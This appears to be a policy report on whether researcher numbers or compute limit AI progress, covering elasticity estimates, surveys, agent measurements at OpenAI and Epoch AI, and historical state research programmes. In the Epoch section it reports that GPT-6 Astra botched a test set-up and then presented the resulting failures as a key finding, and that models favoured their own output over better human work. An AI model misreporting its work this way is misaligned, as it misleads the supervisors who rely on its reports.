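Critics of the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself have used an elasticity of about 0.7, estimated for American factories. Forethought thinks a ceiling as low as six is implausible. Unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and make every part of the code faster, savings that have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought bases this on informed intuition, not measurement. Its best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

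The ceiling matters much less for human researchers, because their number can't grow a thousandfold. Doubling the researchers in the worked example multiplies research effort by 1.30 to 1.32 across Forethought's preferred range.

Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and that each experiment takes less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Forethought made a similar point in an earlier report, noting that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

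Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If only those experiments counted, as some might object, progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

That is strong evidence against the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu. If researchers and frontier experiments were nearly perfect complements, hiring more researchers couldn't have made up for the fall. But the results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest a way the estimate could still be right. New ideas may have become rarer while old ones grew more valuable with scale, so that measured progress looked steady.

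Studies of the wider economy give some support to Forethought's position. Estimates over longer periods tend to show that labour and capital replace each other more easily, probably because companies need time to reorganise. A lab that suddenly lost access to chips might do badly for a year and then adapt. DeepSeek's savings on training costs fit this pattern, although one lab's example can't show how much adaptation is possible in general.

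### What researchers say they lack

CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success, a priority for extra money, and a limit on which projects they took on. *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 conference paper, reports a similar result from more than 500 participants. Both studies found few differences between academics and people in industry. They may draw on the same survey, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

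These answers are weak evidence about frontier labs, because the surveys covered AI researchers in general, most of whom don't train frontier models. Researchers also choose projects that fit the compute they have. A professor who gave up on training large models years ago may now have enough compute for every planned project, but would still do different research with a thousand times as much.

Researchers at leading companies see compute as a tighter limit when they imagine a very large increase in labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews from 2025 in which five of them were asked how much faster a past project would have gone with about 900 times as much cognitive labour from AI copies. They expected compute for experiments to become the likely bottleneck. This is consistent with the surveys, because a team that is short of good people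 today would still run out of chips long before its staff had grown 900-fold.

There seems to be no published survey in which staff at frontier labs choose between fewer colleagues and fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose similar questions for research managers. Strong complementarity between researchers and compute would be unlikely if managers expected twice the researchers to bring a third more progress, and plausible if they expected almost no gain. Their answers couldn't distinguish an elasticity of substitution of 1 from one of 2.58, because both imply nearly the same gain. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

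### Treating all researchers as equal

All these estimates treat people as interchangeable. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard formula, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Few people in the field would believe that, however large the group.

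The limited evidence suggests that researcher quality matters a great deal. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a sixfold speed-up. In the worked example with an elasticity of 1, that speed-up requires 88 times as many researchers, so each top employee would have to be worth 88 median ones. With an elasticity of 2.58, each would have to be worth about 19, and with an elasticity of 0.1, no number of median researchers would be enough.

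Eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may overrate brilliance. But the formula is probably also wrong to count a better researcher as several ordinary ones, because much of the best researchers' value comes from deciding which experiments deserve compute. Someone who chooses so well that half as many experiments are enough has in effect doubled the lab's compute. In the example with an elasticity of 1, doubling compute multiplies research effort by 1.52, compared with 1.32 for doubling the staff. A shortage of chips could then make the best researchers more valuable while making additional ordinary researchers less useful.

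Tadepalli's alternative model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, some of which a less capable worker can't do at all. Tadepalli uses it to compare AI systems with people, but it can also compare two groups of people. Suppose ordinary researchers can do half of the tasks and only exceptional ones can do the rest. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, an unlimited number of ordinary researchers could raise output to at most about six times what the exceptional ones would achieve alone. Doubling the number of exceptional researchers would double that limit. The one-half share is invented, because nobody has measured how much of the work at a frontier lab only a few people can do.

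## Measurements of AI systems doing research

The economic models use the number of researchers at a lab as an input, but that number is becoming harder to define. AI agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) now do part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. If agents can replace people, a shortage of researchers will slow progress less than it used to. Two studies from November 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about how close agents are to doing so, mainly because OpenAI studied pieces of work its researchers chose to hand over, while Epoch AI studied whole assignments.

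### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports OpenAI's figures on real tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents finished without human intervention.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered even more than the length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

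OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the doubling from 23% to 46% doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became twice as good. In a made-up example, agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 22% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 60%, the rate rises to 46% with the same agents.

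The figures could also understate the real improvement, because people give harder work to agents they trust. OpenAI's September report on the same subject describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

According to the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each session succeeded, and excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended work is probably the hardest to judge, so excluding these sessions may remove many of the tasks that agents do worst. OpenAI has since updated the method. The company uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

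At the prices it charges customers, OpenAI values its median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. At these prices, the median researcher's agents cost more than a junior researcher, whose salary of about $350,000 comes to roughly $1,400 per working day. OpenAI's own costs for running the agents are presumably lower. Part of the increase since August may come from a switch to more expensive models.

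The agents already seem to have replaced one kind of scarce expertise. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### Whole assignments at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its staff's regular work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and held them to the standard it expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task has a list of requirements, and a model's score is the share it meets. Epoch could hand over a task only if a model scored 100%. In the October results, the two best models averaged 65%.

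In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November results. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

Epoch's choice of tasks partly guarantees a result like "none on any task". Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models pass, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for them.

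In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and a supervisor who skimmed the write-up could easily have believed it. In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt, and prefer their own output to better work by people.

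OpenAI's and Epoch's results are compatible because a project usually fails if any essential part of it fails. If a project has five essential parts and an agent gets each one right 79% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole project only 31% of the time. If it gets each part right 46% of the time, it completes the project 2% of the time. OpenAI's figures are therefore more useful for estimating how much time agents save, and Epoch's are more useful for judging whether a lab could do without the person in charge.

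The work also differs from building frontier models. Epoch studies AI but doesn't build these models, and a graphic designer's taste has little to do with training them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports poor performance on open-ended projects, but doesn't settle whether further progress depends on such projects. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

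### How much faster research goes

A lab can save many hours of work by using AI and still improve its models only slightly faster. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

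Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind this estimate.

A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's report allows another rough estimate. It asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. If the two losses would hurt equally, and researchers and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, compute has a weight of about 0.59 in research effort and staff 0.41. Either loss then has the same effect:

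0.6^0.41 ≈ 0.7^0.59 ≈ 0.81

On this reading, keeping the agents is worth about 19% of a team's research effort, so having them raises effort by about 23% (1 ÷ 0.81). The question was hypothetical, and the two medians may come from different people. Still, the weight of 0.59 is close to what the salary share of training costs implies, and these answers are the closest evidence of how frontier staff value colleagues relative to chips.

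A gain of 23% is far below METR's estimate of 90%. The estimates cover different companies, and METR looked only at clearly defined tasks, where AI probably helps most.

### When progress would sustain itself

Better agents speed up research, which in turn produces better agents. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, this loop would keep accelerating progress with no growth in staff or compute if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

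The 15% comes from two estimates. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added around 6.5 points to a model's score, so one point costs roughly 15% more compute, or 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so that 1% more effort has brought about 1% more efficiency:

1 ÷ (6.5 × 1) ≈ 0.15

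If a model that is one point better makes research 15% more productive, it adds just enough research effort to reach the next point at the same pace. If the gain is smaller than 15%, progress slows unless the lab hires more people or buys more chips, so human researchers still limit the pace.

Their estimate of the current value is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly found any gain in productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and 16 steps of 9% make about four:

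1.09^16 ≈ 4

To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

Both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, not threefold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows how the threshold changes with this rate if the other assumptions stay the same.

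| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 24% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |
| 50-fold | 4% |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls below the present estimate of 9%, and the conclusion reverses. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold, because each unit of effort would have produced less progress than the model assumes.

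Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate because engineers reported it themselves. It also covers only people's work, and research needs compute too. If staff have a weight of 0.4, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort only 1.74-fold, or about 3.5% per point.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

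Tadepalli uses a different model and gets an equally inconclusive result, with progress sustaining itself in 49% of simulations. The share is 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, so 49% is probably too high if such a shortage slows research. Measuring how fast algorithms improve would do more to settle this question than any other measurement.

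A self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow. Agents might become very good at improving whatever a computer can score automatically, while other abilities lag behind.

### Proofs found by AI

Theoretical work suits AI systems because a computer can check a finished proof. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that its AI had found. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026).

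Linear programming means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums, such as the cheapest way to supply fifty shops from six warehouses. Earlier algorithms with a general guarantee of efficiency could need more steps when the numbers had more digits. The number of arithmetic steps the new algorithm needs depends only on the number of quantities and limits. The mathematician Steve Smale asked whether such an algorithm exists in his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and few people had the training to attempt the problem.

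OpenAI has also announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. A lab with a strong enough model can therefore get such results without employing specialists in each area, although it may still need them to check results that a computer hasn't checked. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day.

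No published case seems to show a proof like these speeding up AI progress. Developers don't use linear programming to train language models. A strongly polynomial algorithm limits the number of steps in the worst case, but it isn't necessarily faster than existing software on ordinary problems. It might eventually help with tasks like scheduling work on a cluster, but existing methods already do those well.

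The theory that frontier labs need most is harder to check. A proof checker can't determine whether a change that works in a small trial will also work at frontier scale, so a lab has to run the experiment, which takes compute. The closest evidence that AI contributes to this kind of theory comes from OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra.

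### What stays scarce

This evidence may mean that the number of researchers in a country will matter less and compute will matter more. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day for each researcher. A lab can add agents as fast as it can add chips, with no need for visas or doctoral programmes. Demand for chips also seems to exceed supply. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, researchers soon used about 85% of the freed chips for other training and experiments. On this reading, a country with many researchers but few chips, such as China, would be short of both experiments and research agents.

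Alternatively, automation may raise the value of the few people who choose problems and judge results. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. If agents produce ten times as many results, somebody has to spot any experiments with a faulty set-up, and the researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised agents' judgement.

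Under Tadepalli's model, either reading could be right, depending on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose a lab has 5.7 agents for every researcher, and each agent is worth one person on the tasks it can do. Equating an agent with a person is a guess, since running time is a poor measure of useful output. The table uses Tadepalli's central value for how easily one research task can replace another, and leaves out compute for experiments.

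| Share of research tasks AI can do | Gain from twice the people | Gain from twice the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 16% |
| 90% | 15% | 84% |

In this example, when AI can do half of the tasks, agents are plentiful and the shortage of people limits progress, so hiring helps far more than buying chips to run more agents. At 90%, people have so little left to do that hiring more of them adds only slightly to total output. Buying chips becomes the better choice at about 85%. Nobody has measured what share of the tasks AI can now do at a frontier lab.

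Research judgement may not stay scarce for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison, by Favaro and Clark at Anthropic, of how well Claude and human researchers make AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. One OpenAI researcher said they had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

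Even if judgement stays scarce, the number of conference authors is a poor measure of it. Perhaps only a few dozen people decide how a frontier lab uses its chips, and many of them no longer publish. China's lead in NeurIPS authors would then be a weak guide to its position, unless a larger pool of researchers also produces more people with exceptional judgement. It probably does, but researchers need experience to develop judgement, and labs may offer less experience if agents take over the work that junior researchers learn from.

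## Past state programmes and funding studies

When a few people choose the direction of research for a whole lab or country, everyone who works under them benefits from their good decisions and suffers from their bad ones. Economists began to analyse this tradeoff in the 1950s, when the United States Air Force had to decide how many competing designs to fund at once. Several large state programmes have since tried setting research priorities centrally.

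### The theory of parallel research

Central priorities let researchers share expensive equipment and keep teams from repeating each other's work. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to argue for coordination. It shows that competing companies may duplicate too much research, even though some duplication is worthwhile when nobody knows which attempt will succeed.

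The danger is that everyone follows the same wrong path. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson, who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, argued for trying several approaches at once. Suppose one approach has a 30% chance of success. Three independent approaches fail only if all of them fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.66

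Funding three approaches instead of one triples the cost and more than doubles the chance of success. The second approach adds 21 percentage points and the third about 15, so the third is worth funding only if success is worth at least seven times the cost of one approach.

The 66% also depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose all three rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, none can work. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to:

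0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.47

Nelson's example was a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The design has a 40% chance of turning out well, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The table adds the strategy of building one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good one, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, criticises Nelson for leaving out.

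| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper than one because the Air Force is less likely to end up with the expensive design. Building them one at a time is the cheapest of the four strategies but also the slowest, so it is best only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

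Nelson concluded in an earlier RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), that parallel work makes the most sense when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Scherer adds that working in sequence becomes more attractive when researchers learn something from each attempt that helps with the next.

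Nelson's argument is about how many approaches are tried, not who pays for them. A central agency can fund three rival methods, and a dozen independent companies can all copy the same one.

### The American wartime research office

In June 1940 President Roosevelt set up a committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush to develop new weapons. A year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which also took over medical research for the war. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traced 2,254 contracts that the office signed with 461 companies, universities and other contractors. The contracts were worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

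The office set its priorities with the military and backed work that might help win the war soon. For instance, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it saw rockets as weapons for a later war. It then looked for the people who could produce good results fastest. Research talent was scarcer than money, and academic physicists led most of the major programmes.

The office concentrated radar research in a large new laboratory at MIT because a radar system was hard to divide among separate teams. Its programmes also produced advances in electronics, jet propulsion and malaria treatment. Some of its projects failed, including an attempt to synthesise penicillin, which did not succeed in time for the war despite early enthusiasm. The mass-produced drug came from mould grown in large tanks, so the Allies would have had far less of it if they had relied on synthesis alone.

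Gross and Sampat also measured patenting after the office closed. They compared clusters, each a single field of technology in one county, by the share of their patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office had funded. More and less heavily funded clusters had grown at the same rate before the war. Doubling a cluster's funded share was associated with 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no wartime funding.

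Most of this growth came from new companies starting up and others moving in, rather than from the wartime contractors or continued government research money in the same places. In the county that includes MIT and Harvard, patenting in computers and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back afterwards, but by 1965 it was more than ten times its pre-war level.

These local estimates don't measure the national gain, because a company that moves from one county to another widens the gap between them without adding anything nationally. For a national estimate, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with those in Britain and France. In the most heavily funded fields, American patenting rose over 50% more after the war. The comparison allows for a general slump in Europe, but some of the difference could be due to Cold War military orders for American electronics rather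 than to the office.

Senator Harley Kilgore thought the office had slowed wartime research by giving most of the work to big companies and a few elite universities, and by letting many contractors keep their patents. Bush wanted the money to go to the best scientists, who would choose their own basic research in peacetime. Gross and Sampat can't say whether spreading the money more widely would have worked better, since nobody tried it, but they think Kilgore was right to worry about lasting concentration. In another paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, they warn that the war's lessons have limits elsewhere. A government can rarely count on so many leading scientists dropping their own projects to work on its problems.

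### Weather forecasting by computer

In 1950 a team that included the mathematician John von Neumann made the first computer weather forecasts. They used ENIAC, an American army machine, and needed about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour forecast, so practical use required faster computers. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) compares how five countries turned this demonstration into a daily service.

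| Country | First computer for forecasting | First operational forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

Sweden's early lead owed much to the return of Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had founded MIT's meteorology department and helped von Neumann start his weather group at Princeton. After the war, the Swedish government created a professorship for Rossby in Stockholm, and many former colleagues came to visit. After the United States signalled in 1948 that it would restrict computer exports, the state also built its own computer, with a design strongly influenced by von Neumann's.

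Even so, Sweden's civilian weather service turned Rossby down because it considered the method too experimental. The air force agreed to pay, and the forecasts did very well during a military exercise in 1954. The civilian service didn't start its own forecasts with the method until 1961. If the civilian service had been the only possible sponsor, Sweden could have started several years later.

The American government took a more centralised approach. In 1953 the civilian, air force and navy weather services set up a joint unit with equal numbers of staff from each. The unit chose to issue daily forecasts before they were any good, and an agency that wanted quick results might have closed it in 1956. Computer forecasts began to improve on the earlier standard in 1958 and to outperform human forecasters around 1960.

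Japan had able researchers but little money and no suitable computer. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University began publishing on the subject in 1950, while many of its graduate students worked as tutors to support themselves. The group's largest sponsor was a newspaper. Almost a dozen of the students left for American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s, partly because Japan lacked computing power and its weather agency had few jobs.

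Britain had more expertise than any country except the United States, but it started last. Its research director preferred a more realistic model of the atmosphere that needed far more calculation, even though the weather service was still borrowing computers, at first from a catering company. The choice had some merit, because the simpler American model suited the weather over the eastern United States better than the weather over Britain. But the service's own first computer was about a fortieth as fast as the one Japan bought that year. In 1965 a new director ended the delay by announcing that forecasts would begin within a month, although the staff wanted another six to twelve months.

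Yang notes how closely the dates in the table match. They would partly match anyway, because a weather service tends to buy a computer when it is ready to start forecasting. Five countries are also too few to separate the effect of computers from that of talent or leadership. Still, Japan's experience is good evidence that talent alone wasn't enough, and Britain's is good evidence that a method and machine poorly suited to each other could waste years.

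### Two attempts at machine intelligence in the 1980s

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and ended its main phase ten years later, after spending a little over 50 billion yen (about $400 million at the time). The project aimed to build a new kind of computer that could reason from large stores of knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. Eight electronics companies lent young engineers to a new central institute led by Kazuhiro Fuchi, a researcher from a government laboratory.

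Fuchi and a small group of planners chose to base the whole project on *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The institute designed machines with hundreds of processors to do this quickly, and by 1992 they had roughly reached the lower end of its speed target. But the machines couldn't hold a conversation or translate reliably, and no company turned them into a successful product. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become much faster, and they could run almost any kind of software.

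Critics see the project as the standard example of a government picking the wrong technology. Defenders reply that it trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists and contributed useful research on parallel computing. Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, already existed in the 1980s, but no country had anything close to the computing power or data they needed. If Fuchi's group had chosen them in 1982, it might still have missed its main goal by 1992.

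The American defence research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to Japan. It spent about $1 billion over ten years and promised three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA's managers chose the goals and divided the money among companies and universities, which worked on many parts of the problem.

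The programme's managers disagreed about how to run it. Robert Kahn, who led the agency's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software first and then see what applications they made possible. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress would pay only for visible military uses. The resulting plan set fixed dates for demonstrations that depended on research without a predictable schedule. The vehicle drove itself slowly along a test road in good conditions, but the army lost interest. In 1987 a new head of the computing office, Jacob Schwartz, who was sceptical of AI, cut its funding severely. One official could do a lot of damage because the agency paid for much of the field.

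The programme didn't produce anything like general machine intelligence, but it supported early parallel supercomputers and computer vision research. It also helped fund a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University, which a small neural network learned to steer in the late 1980s by imitating a human driver. Whether the programme was worth $1 billion depends largely on how much credit it deserves for work that other funders also supported.

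### Long-term funding for people and short grants for projects

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. This comes closer than case studies can to showing what the same scientists would have done under different rules. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, chooses promising people and funds them for about five years at a time. They can change projects freely, and the first review is lenient. The government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly gives grants of three to five years for projects that scientists have planned in detail.

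Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They drew the comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on NIH grants. They removed people with no good match in the other group, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointed scientists, and then compared how each group's output changed.

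| Outcome | Effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the most cited 5% | +55% |
| Papers in the most cited 1% | +97% |
| Papers less cited than any of the scientist's earlier ones | +35% |

The appointed scientists had more big successes and more failures, which is consistent with taking bigger risks. They also moved further from their earlier topics. The gains took four or five years to appear, so a funder that judged the scheme after three years would have seen almost no benefit.

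The institute didn't choose scientists at random, and its judges may have picked people who were about to do exceptional work anyway. The increase in flops makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The appointed scientists' generous budgets are a more serious problem, since these scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar than the NIH's scientists.

The study is also only indirect evidence about centrally set priorities, because scientists proposed the topics of the NIH projects too. It tests whether researchers do better when they can change course and survive an early failure. A government could set a firm goal and still give researchers that freedom.

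### The price of changing topic

The NIH also tries to steer research by setting aside money for particular topics, such as brain tumours in children or treatments for opioid abuse. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) studied topics offered roughly $2 million to $3 million each. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of NIH budget limits unrelated to their proposals. Funded applicants published more than those who missed out, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

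Myers estimated what it costs to redirect a scientist by looking at who chose to apply for funding. If scientists ignore a large pot of money for a topic far from their own work but compete for a small one close to it, he can infer how much money it would take to make them switch. He estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any common type of NIH grant provides. An abstract of an earlier version, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that even a fairly small change would take an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funds.

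Scientists care far more about the topic than about the money on offer. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that interest falls sharply as the topic gets further from a scientist's earlier work. The effect on the chance of applying is roughly 100 times as large for a scientist whose earlier work is in the top 1% for similarity to the topic as for one at the 80th percentile. Most scientists who respond to a new priority were therefore already working on something very close to it.

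Targeted funding is expensive, but the scientists who pursue it may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost, according to the abstract of the published study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020). The earlier version of the study found that costs and benefits were about equal.

The $4 million estimate comes from a model of how scientists decide, so it is less certain than the comparison of winners and losers. It also applies to established biomedical researchers, who have equipment, staff and a reputation tied to one subject. Students who haven't yet chosen a field should be much cheaper to attract. A company can assign its employees to a new project, although some may leave if they dislike it.

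### Where central direction has worked

Central direction seems to work better when the goal is clear and the main task is to apply a known method at large scale, and worse when nobody knows which method will work. Radar and the American weather unit are examples of the first situation. Researchers had already shown that the basic idea worked, and progress depended on bringing together enough people and machines. The Fifth Generation project is an example of the second, and the life scientists who made more breakthroughs when they could change course are a less direct one.

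The atomic bomb is an exception, since a centrally run project succeeded within three years even though nobody knew in 1942 how to produce enough material for a bomb. According to Scherer, American officials initially backed five production methods, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. They also developed two bomb designs and used both. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. A project that had relied on the centrifuge alone would probably have failed. If five independent methods each had a 30% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that at least one worked.

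The number of methods a programme funds therefore seems to matter more than whether the government runs it. But funding several isn't always enough. Strategic Computing spread its money widely, but much of its AI work relied on the same belief that programmers could write down enough rules to make a machine intelligent. The physicists who worked on the bomb had a much better theory, which gave them good reasons to think that each of their methods could work in principle. The main uncertainty was whether engineers could build the plants in time.

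British weather forecasting is an exception to the other half of the rule, because the research director's choice of method held the country back even though the target was clear and the basic idea was proven.

The rule is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. In 1982, Fuchi's planners could have argued that logic programming was a proven method that only needed faster machines.

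## Central priorities in present-day AI research

The Chinese and American governments now leave far more technical choices to researchers than Fuchi's planners did in 1982. The two governments mostly decide which inputs to fund and what people should use AI for. Executives at frontier labs make larger commitments to particular methods, and some run their labs more centrally than either government runs its country's research.

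### China's plans since 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

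The plan's research topics included swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing, natural language, and unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. Large language models combine the last two, but the planners didn't single them out, and Google researchers had published the Transformer only a month earlier. The State Council wanted companies to choose the technical approach, under a principle it called "Market-Dominant".

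A new office in the science ministry was to carry out the plan. It would run one large programme for basic theory and add AI to many existing ones. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) covers the next step, a three-year action plan in which the industry ministry gave companies more immediate guidance and some measurable targets.

The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 is mainly about using AI. According to CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), the government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sent the document to every province and ministry, and some ministries then wrote versions for their own industries. CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) covers the energy version. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* includes a target of 1,000 "benchmark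 enterprises". Under AI Plus, the government also promises researchers more computing clusters and better datasets, and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. The initiative supports "multi-path technology exploration" but sets no specific requirements for research methods.

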